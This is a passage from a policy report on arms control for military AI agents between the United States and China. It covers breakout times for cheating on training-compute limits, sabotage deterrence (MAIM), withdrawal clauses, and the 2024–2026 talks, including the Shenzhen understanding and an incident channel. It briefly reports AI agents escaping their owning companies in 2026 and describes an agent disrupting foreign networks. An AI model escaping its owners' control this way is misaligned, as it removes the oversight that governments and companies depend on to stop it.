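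If the cheater had hidden and installed its chips before the agreement began, it would need only 160 days. The table leaves the other country's time at 270 days, which is generous because that country would have missed the buying and building and so would probably notice later.

A cheater could also resume training from the saved weights of a legal model. A developer might already have one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit. Adding the 10²⁵ FLOP needed to reach 10²⁶ would take only 10 days with 29,000 chips, or 100 days with 2,900 chips, which would be much easier to hide.

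Better training methods shorten the time every year. At the rate Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite for their draft treaty, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, so the 100 days of training would become 33 after one year. A training run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then produce the same ability, and it would be legal unless the two countries had lowered the limit.

| Cheater's starting point | Cheater needs | Other side needs | Breakout time |
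|---|---|---|---|
| No chips, no model | 360 days | 270 days | 90 days |
| The same, after a year of better methods | 293 days | 270 days | 23 days |
| No chips, a model just under the limit | 270 days | 270 days | 0 days |
| Hidden chips, no model | 160 days | 270 days | −110 days |
| Hidden chips, a model just under the limit, a year of better methods | 63 days | 270 days | −207 days |

Agreeing on responses in advance could save the other side at most 60 days, which is too little in the cases in the last two rows of the table. A careful count of chips at the start would help more, because it would force most cheaters to start from the cases at the top of the table.

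A finished agent does not immediately provide a military advantage, though. Perry World House argues that how fast armed forces absorb AI matters more than how fast the technology advances, and expects absorption to take years. Adding one year for this delay would make every figure in the table positive. That is less reassuring for cyberattack agents, which a small team can use without retraining an army, or for an AI that speeds up its own development.

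A ban on particular uses gives almost no breakout time. When only a software setting enforces the ban, other countries can punish a violator for changing it, but they can't respond in time to prevent the change.

### Responses short of sabotage

The mildest response to a suspected violation is to ask for an explanation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission where their officials could raise suspicions about missiles in private. Such talks would be even more useful in an agreement on AI agents, because an agent can break the agreement without its government's knowledge. But a cheater can use the talks to gain time, and a month of them would use up a third of the 90 days in the example. A short deadline for letting inspectors in would limit the delay.

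A supplier could then withhold chips and online services. It can cut off a service within hours, but chips it has already delivered keep working. The threat also works only if the other side has something to lose. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it would have to start selling them before it could threaten to stop. China can apply pressure too, as it did in 2025 when it limited exports of rare earths, metals that foreign factories need to make magnets.

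Broader economic sanctions would come next. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit in advance to sanctions and diplomatic consequences if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. Washington would keep most of the detailed plan classified and publish a shorter, vaguer statement to influence adversaries. Committing to sanctions in advance could also save time after a treaty violation. But sanctions tend to work slowly, and they would hurt both countries because the two trade so much with each other.

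International law also allows a country to suspend its own duties under a treaty after a serious breach by the other party. When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sharing some of the data the treaty required, though both said they would keep to the limits on warheads. A threat to suspend is believable because it is easy to carry out and needs nobody's approval. The threat would put more pressure on China, since American laboratories have far more compute and would gain more if both countries were free to train again. But carrying it out would leave both countries racing instead of one.

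No court or council can compel the United States or China to comply. Both have a veto in the UN Security Council, and the November 2025 draft would also give both a veto in its own council. Each government would therefore judge the other's compliance. A joint technical body could at least establish the facts, and the agreement could specify which duties lapse if inspectors wait more than, say, 14 days for access.

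The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to prevent a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. A voting rule can thus restore sanctions formally, but it can't make a great power apply them, let alone accept sanctions against itself.

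### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each side deters the other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage and disable the project before it succeeds. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

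In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, like Katzke and Futerman, that rivals would see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival and try to stop it. Rivals would have the means, because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and only a few suppliers make the chips. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

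Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government might start by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, to bombing data centres or power supplies, and finally to wider hostilities. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, a government threatens to attack first to stop an AI project, rather than to retaliate for an attack.

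According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss which work would provoke an attack, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities. They also advise against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a breakout.

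*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds conditions from general deterrence theory. A red line (the act that triggers the response) must be one that a country has to cross to reach its goal, and others must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. The government making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened government must stand to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line, and it must care about such losses.

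### Red lines and hidden projects

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without people, as the main red line. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin, since fully automated research is the last step before the danger. Developers could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Amodei's warning about recursive self-improvement suggests that this is already a practical problem.

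Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for others to notice. The comparison with the grid supports their argument only partly, because a blackout is sudden and visible to everyone, while a laboratory that goes from automating 50 percent of its research to 60 percent looks the same from outside.

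*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, doubts that governments can see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because DeepSeek had built it with much less hardware than they expected. Governments may also have to monitor several laboratories working at many sites.

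States can misjudge what a rival is doing. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a secret AI project and attacks. Washington might also miss a real project because China hid it or spread false information. More intensive spying has a risk too, because a spy sent to assess a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

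Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that MAIM would reduce them by pushing governments to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to get them by making the threat. A negotiated agreement could avoid this problem, since the two countries could accept some inspections for reasons other than the threat and take their red lines from the agreement's text. An undeclared data centre would be much easier to define as a violation than a dangerous degree of automation.

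### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage might only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last good copy after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the simulation exercises the critique describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either.

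Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose a government values success at 100 and expects sabotage to stop its project four times out of five. It gets nothing if it gives up, but has a one-in-five chance of 100 if it continues. Giving up becomes the better choice only if sabotage would do more than 25 worth of harm on the same scale, on top of the loss of the project. This suggests that the threat would have to include attacks on more than the project itself, which would bring a greater risk of war.

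Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. Preparing for sabotage would take money and time, and the threat could steer a racing government away from the riskiest methods. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying MAIM would prevent a bid for dominance.

Better defences might also make the system more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. But weak defences conflict with non-proliferation, because a laboratory that leaves itself open to Chinese sabotage to reassure Beijing is also easier for criminals to steal from. Inspections seem a better way to reassure a rival than weak security.

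### The pressure to strike first

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a nuclear standoff can be stable. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the attacker's loss from carrying out the strike itself. Attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is 50 percent and 910 when π is 10 percent.

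This calculation assumes that a government is safe if it waits. The paper argues that a race to AGI is different, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could never strike back. If waiting therefore carries an expected loss of W, the prize needed to justify an attack falls to (I + (1 − π)D − W)/π. With π at 50 percent and W at 51, that prize is zero, so the government would attack just to avoid falling behind. Each government has a further reason to go first if it knows that the other might reason this way.

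Fearon doubts that the loser would be helpless. He expects countermeasures to protect its nuclear forces, and in the collection by Kreps and colleagues he lists decoys, varied plans, and command systems with no link to outside networks. He adds that nobody could fully test a disarming attack beforehand. But Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues agree that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

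The victim of an attack would not always know who was responsible. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford considers MAIM a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, partly because of this attribution problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That may be so, but a government whose data centre burns down because of an electrical fault could still blame its rival and retaliate.

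In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the odds that the deterrence argument holds if the United States is in the lead. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Together these give about a 25 percent chance, which is a weak basis for national security, although the estimates are one analyst's judgements and small changes in each would move the total a good deal.

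Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to keep the peace that depend less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war by choosing not to threaten its adversaries' existence. Delaney points out that little would hold Washington to such a promise once it had overwhelming power.

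Threats of sabotage will probably exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, because intelligence agencies already prepare for such operations. They make more sense as a last resort to back up an agreement with clear limits than as a replacement for one. Even then, they would work best against a few large data centres and hardly at all against agents on ordinary military servers.

### Iran, North Korea and other third countries

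The United States and China would have much more power over other countries than over each other. Together, they could cut off almost any country's supply of advanced chips. They would find it harder to use force, since a data centre in Malaysia may serve American, Chinese and local customers.

In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by attacking it. That June, Israel and then the United States had bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. The bombs badly damaged buildings and machines, but inspectors then lost access to the uranium and could no longer account for all of it. In November 2026, Perry World House wrote that American and Israeli efforts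 to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away had not so far succeeded.

A large data centre would be an easier target than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. Bombing a data centre would seriously delay the training of new models but do little about existing ones, because copies of their weights could be anywhere. The bombed country's government would probably also expel inspectors, so the attackers would know less about whatever survived.

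North Korea developed nuclear weapons while other governments held back. It announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the required three months' notice ran out. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul, and the two countries made a deal instead. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The next month it announced that its withdrawal would take effect within a day, saying it had already served the rest of the notice in 1993. Other governments never agreed on whether this was legal. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first bomb test in 2006, and the sanctions did not end the programme.

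A country could do something similar with AI by accepting chips under supervision, learning to use them, and then expelling the inspectors. American nuclear cooperation agreements give the United States the right to demand certain supplies back in such cases, but it can't easily recover them if the other government refuses. Chips that stopped working without a regularly renewed permit would be a stronger guarantee, but buyers would have to accept that someone else could disable them.

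The United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, but has not attacked North Korea since it built some. If the United States and China likewise threaten force against countries that are close to a banned AI capability but leave alone those that already have it, weaker governments that fear attack will have good reason to acquire it quickly.

### Leaving an agreement and letting it lapse

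Most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a notice period that gives the other members time to react. The United States gave the required six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. American presidents have left several treaties without the Senate's approval, so China would have to consider whether a later president might withdraw from an AI agreement.

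In the worked example, a government that already has chips and a model just under the limit needs only 70 more days to reach the banned capability. If it gives three months' notice and waits out that period, it gets there 160 days after its announcement. The other country has nothing to detect or confirm, so it needs only 60 days to respond, which leaves a breakout time of 100 days. If the same government cheats secretly, breakout time is −200 days, meaning the response comes 200 days after the government reaches the capability. An agreement should therefore make open withdrawal tolerable, because a member that feels trapped may choose to cheat.

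The notice period for withdrawal is useful only if inspections continue until it ends, so an AI agreement should require that. It should also require a full notice period after every new announcement of withdrawal, which would close the loophole that North Korea used. Chips that a member received under the agreement could stay under supervision after the member left.

An agreement with a fixed end date can lapse without anyone breaking it, as New START did in February 2026. Perry World House cites Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons attempts to extend that treaty failed. The United States and Russia could then legally add warheads, but adding large numbers would take months or years. If a limit on AI training lapsed, a company could within days switch its chips from serving customers to training a bigger model. The United States and China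 would also start preparing well before the end date, because each would have less cooperation left to lose as it approached.

Negotiators could soften this by loosening the limits gradually. If a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP doubled every six months after the end date, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. Neither country would gain much from being ready on the first day, and both would have time to negotiate a new agreement while some of the old one still applied.

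## What Washington, Beijing and the United Nations have agreed and refused

The United States and China have so far agreed to little on AI agents beyond holding talks. Most countries at the United Nations want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but a few military powers have kept such rules out of the text. The table lists the main steps up to 4 December 2026.

| Step | Form | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
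| US-China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | One meeting, no joint statement | Nothing |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political promise | One use: letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Separate written accounts, few details | Nothing |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Unwritten, described by one American official | One use, if he is right: major military operations without a person |
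| Military AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Non-binding pledges | Nothing for the United States and China, which did not sign the latest one |
| UN General Assembly votes, 2025 and 2026 | Recommendations | Nothing |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Two years to write an instrument | Nothing yet, but it could limit a use |

None of these steps limits how capable an agent may be, how many a country may run, or who may obtain one.

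### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry.

Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in a statement quoted by War on the Rocks. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement also covers only the decision itself, so AI may still report an incoming attack and recommend a response. Little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent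 said at the time that the two countries would set up a "protocol", partly to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. That is probably the closest the two governments have come to discussing non-proliferation in public.

By September the United States was focusing on AI accidents. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments accepted the idea but published separate accounts of it.

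Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarises the American fact sheet, which announces a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would meet by November and a communication channel for incidents. The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". In the Chinese account, which War on the Rocks quotes, the term is still AI, and the two countries "continue" a dialogue instead of creating one. Beijing also included the aims of jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping AI under human control, which do not appear in the reported American wording.

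Joint action against misuse could develop into a non-proliferation agreement because it is directed at third parties. The term "human control" is much vaguer and could mean that an officer approves every strike or that the Communist Party supervises what chatbots tell people.

Trump made clear that he thought he had conceded little. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up its technology to China. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", though public models suggest it is about seven months. If he believes his own estimate, he has less reason to accept limits than he would with the shorter lead.

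### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Negotiators would need shared tests before they could agree on any limit based on test results, although exchanging test methods does not itself set any limits.

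Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he described it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should be launched unless a human is involved.

These are different rules. Suppose a general orders a week of air strikes and lets agents choose all 1,000 targets. He has kept the last rule, because a human launched the operation, but he has broken the first rule up to 1,000 times. Whether he has broken the middle rule depends on whether a single strike counts as a major action.

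Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi wanted the countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said but doesn't confirm it, because the article does not mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding.

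Trump's remarks were also vague. According to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum restrictions on AI would be good. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions. In the same week, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The full text, in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders could easily have added a line on human control of nuclear weapons, which would have extended the 2024 promise to Russia.

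Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He wants concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. These would be useful to the dialogue because officials could test each version of Bessent's rule against the same scenario.

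There may still be a written version. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. No later AI agreement was publicly known by 4 December.

### How an incident channel would work

The best-known model is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. It carried text because leaders speaking through an interpreter can mishear or reply too quickly. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Operators sent test messages around the clock to detect a broken line before a crisis.

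During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war.

A message about an AI agent would need more technical detail. The country under attack would send the time, the affected systems, the network addresses and perhaps a sample of the code. The other government would ask its armed forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies whether the agent was theirs. If it was, the government would have it shut down and send whatever the victim needed to find any remaining copies. If it wasn't, the government could at least share what it knew about who was renting the servers.

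In the invented crisis described earlier, an American cyber agent disables a Chinese radar relay at 02:00 while cutting off a criminal gang. Suppose a Chinese officer asks about the radar at 02:10, and the Americans find the agent's action in its logs and reply by 02:30. That is too late for the Chinese duty officer, who has only ten minutes to decide whether to move the missile launchers. But it is an hour before both governments wake their leaders, and it would give the American admiral a good reason not to send bombers.

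This works only if the people on duty can read the agents' logs and are allowed to answer without waiting for a minister. Bessent and He are economic officials, so if the channel runs through their offices, someone would still have to bring in the military before anything useful could happen. The two countries also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News. An incident like this one would need both the channel and the memorandum.

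An honest answer can also be embarrassing, because to explain the dead radar the Americans would have to admit that their agent had been disrupting connections in a Chinese data centre. They could say only that it was an accident and that they had stopped the agent, but Beijing would have to trust them. A government could also call a deliberate attack an accident to delay retaliation. If agents can break into networks, the channel also needs its own equipment and codes, because otherwise an agent could block or forge a warning.

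The agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to companies, and a government can't warn anyone about an escape that the company hasn't noticed or reported. After the Hugging Face attack, a message from a foreign victim could have prompted Washington to ask every large AI laboratory to check its logs. That might have shortened the week OpenAI took to trace the attack.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. If the threshold is low, officials will receive so many reports of ordinary hacking that they may miss a serious one. If it is high, they may argue about whether something qualifies while the incident gets worse. A short list of incidents might work better than a general definition. It could cover any agent that its owner can no longer stop, and any AI incident that affects nuclear forces or early warning. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping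 aos EUA para manter a IA*, the governments still had to settle the channel's details when the leaders met in Shenzhen.

Earlier US-China hotlines have a poor record. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then a senior White House official, complained that the existing hotline rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withdraw military contact to show displeasure, so a hotline may be least reliable when relations are worst.

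### Summits and votes

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. Both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's statement, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the document and China did not. Neither signed at the summit in Spain in February 2026. The pledges are not binding, so refusing them suggests that both governments have become more protective of their freedom of action.

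Votes in the UN General Assembly show a similar change in the American position. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports the votes on two resolutions from December 2025.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | In favour or absent |

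The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed two UN resolutions. One urges governments to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the other arranged three days of informal discussions on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Neither resolution restricts anything. The United States had supported the earlier 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration partly explains the reversal, along with international tensions and objections to the text.

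The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a new forum on AI governance, but both are limited to civilian uses, and the weapons talks cover only weapons. The informal discussions are the only one of these UN processes that clearly covers a military agent that plans campaigns or breaks into networks.

### The weapons conference of November 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, but that majority could not override an objection when the convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

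Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He wants a treaty and is openly angry, but he follows the drafts closely. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most countries then supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening the draft contained alternatives to nearly every important word, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate".

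On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were discussing whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the conference had dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

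Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but his evidence against Russia is more specific. He identifies the words Russia refused and reports that its chief delegate claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. He says more generally that the United States helped weaken the text and got the result it wanted.

He does not mention China, but it must at least have let the mandate pass, because the decision needed consensus. China generally supports rules but tries to keep them narrow. In 2018 Chinese delegates favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China, like the United States, Russia and Israel, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it because a rule limited to lethal systems might not cover those that only injure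 people or destroy equipment.

The outcome is a small step forward. The experts were previously asked to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", but they must now write the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to Anews, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because a binding protocol remains possible but Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028.

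Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus system. The General Assembly decides by vote, and willing countries negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN. Either route could produce stronger text much sooner, but the United States, Russia and China would probably stay out, as they have with the landmine ban.

### What Washington wants and fears

The American government wants an agreement that stops others from misusing AI without slowing American companies. Bessent's statements suggest he wants to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, get early warning of incidents, and stop Chinese developers from copying American models, which he calls theft. He also alleges that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and regards the American lead as the best defence against them.

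Some of these aims conflict. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026) reports that Bessent told Congress in September he wanted more American open models, to make Chinese ones less attractive. But the non-state actors he wanted in May to exclude can also get open models. An agreement to withhold the weights of dangerous models would therefore restrict an American policy as well as a Chinese one.

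Washington mainly fears that limits on AI would make it lose its lead. Before Xi's September visit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He also dislikes international bodies that could make rules for American firms.

A formal treaty would face another obstacle at home because it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Some want much stricter rules, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. But HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* reports that Democrats also want tougher export controls, which would make Beijing less willing to sign. An unwritten understanding would not need Senate approval,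 but the next president could drop it without telling anyone.

### What Beijing wants and fears

China's government wants the United States to treat it as an equal. At the White House, Xi described the two countries as leading AI nations with a shared responsibility to manage the technology. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give China a large role in writing the rules. In September China's defence minister, Dong Jun, urged countries to oppose exclusive blocs and to narrow gaps in development.

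China also has security reasons to cooperate. China warned in a 2021 position paper, quoted in War on the Rocks, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability. It has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it has more to fear from an American system that finds its missiles or falsely reports a launch.

China mainly fears that limits would make the American lead permanent. It has made much the same argument about nuclear weapons for years. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China refuses three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. American officials have given Beijing good reason for suspicion. Trump boasts about the lead, and Bessent wants to preserve it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that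 Bessent's department wrote November's chip rule with the National Security Council. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

Both governments therefore fear that an agreement would help the other. Which of them is right depends on the terms. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test, the best Chinese model scores 93, and both countries gain a point a month. If both freeze their models at present levels, the United States stays seven points ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. If both instead accept a cap of 100, China reaches it in seven months and the American lead disappears.

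Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two governments discuss chips in separate meetings, to create a better atmosphere for talks on AI. Separating the two subjects is sensible for an incident channel, which works the same way whichever country has more chips. It would be much harder in talks about capability, because the supply of chips largely determines what each country would give up.

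### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make NIPP's case against AI arms control, which starts from the claim that Beijing wants an agreement and would cheat on it. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the article's middle section, with their editing.)

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because US courts and officials enforce treaty obligations. In China, they argue, politics takes precedence over law, so the Communist Party could quietly exempt its own companies. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did not punish.

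American prosecutors can be surprisingly aggressive in enforcing a treaty. They once used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to prosecute a Pennsylvania woman who had smeared chemicals on a rival's door handle. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014. A Chinese prosecutor seems unlikely to use an AI treaty against the People's Liberation Army. American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would also make a secret American violation harder to hide than a Chinese one.

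But this difference matters only if an agreement becomes domestic law. American courts cannot enforce the 2024 statement or the Shenzhen understanding. And if Washington suspended its treaty duties after a Chinese breach, the president could ask Congress to lift the matching rules on companies.

The prediction that China would cheat is most convincing where cheating is useful and hard to detect, as with agents on secret military networks. It is weaker for nuclear launch decisions, where cheating would gain China very little. Beijing may also have little interest in AI arms control. It rejected the calls for a slowdown this autumn and abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

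Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny advanced chips, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, rather than negotiate. They cite estimates that control over the key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. If the half-life is five years, a quarter of that control remains after ten. Their policy would therefore delay those countries temporarily, and an agreement might be easier to get while the United States still controlled supplies it could offer in exchange.

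Those who argue that nobody could enforce an AI treaty cite the failures of current controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Such evasion would weaken a policy of denial at least as much as a treaty. Denial would also do nothing to prevent the kind of error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

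### The case for starting with small steps

Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks, sees little appetite for arms control among the great powers and expects them to resist limits on a technology whose military value is still uncertain. She recommends confidence-building measures instead, since the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding an unintended war.

She draws on the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea, without either navy giving up any ships. Among other things, crews were not to simulate attacks on each other. In 1987 the two governments set up centres to exchange messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used this link in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

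Similar rules for agents might require each country to test hacking agents only on networks disconnected from the internet, and to tell the other before a large exercise with autonomous drones. Either government could adopt them without revealing a model's weights or accepting a cap on the model's abilities.

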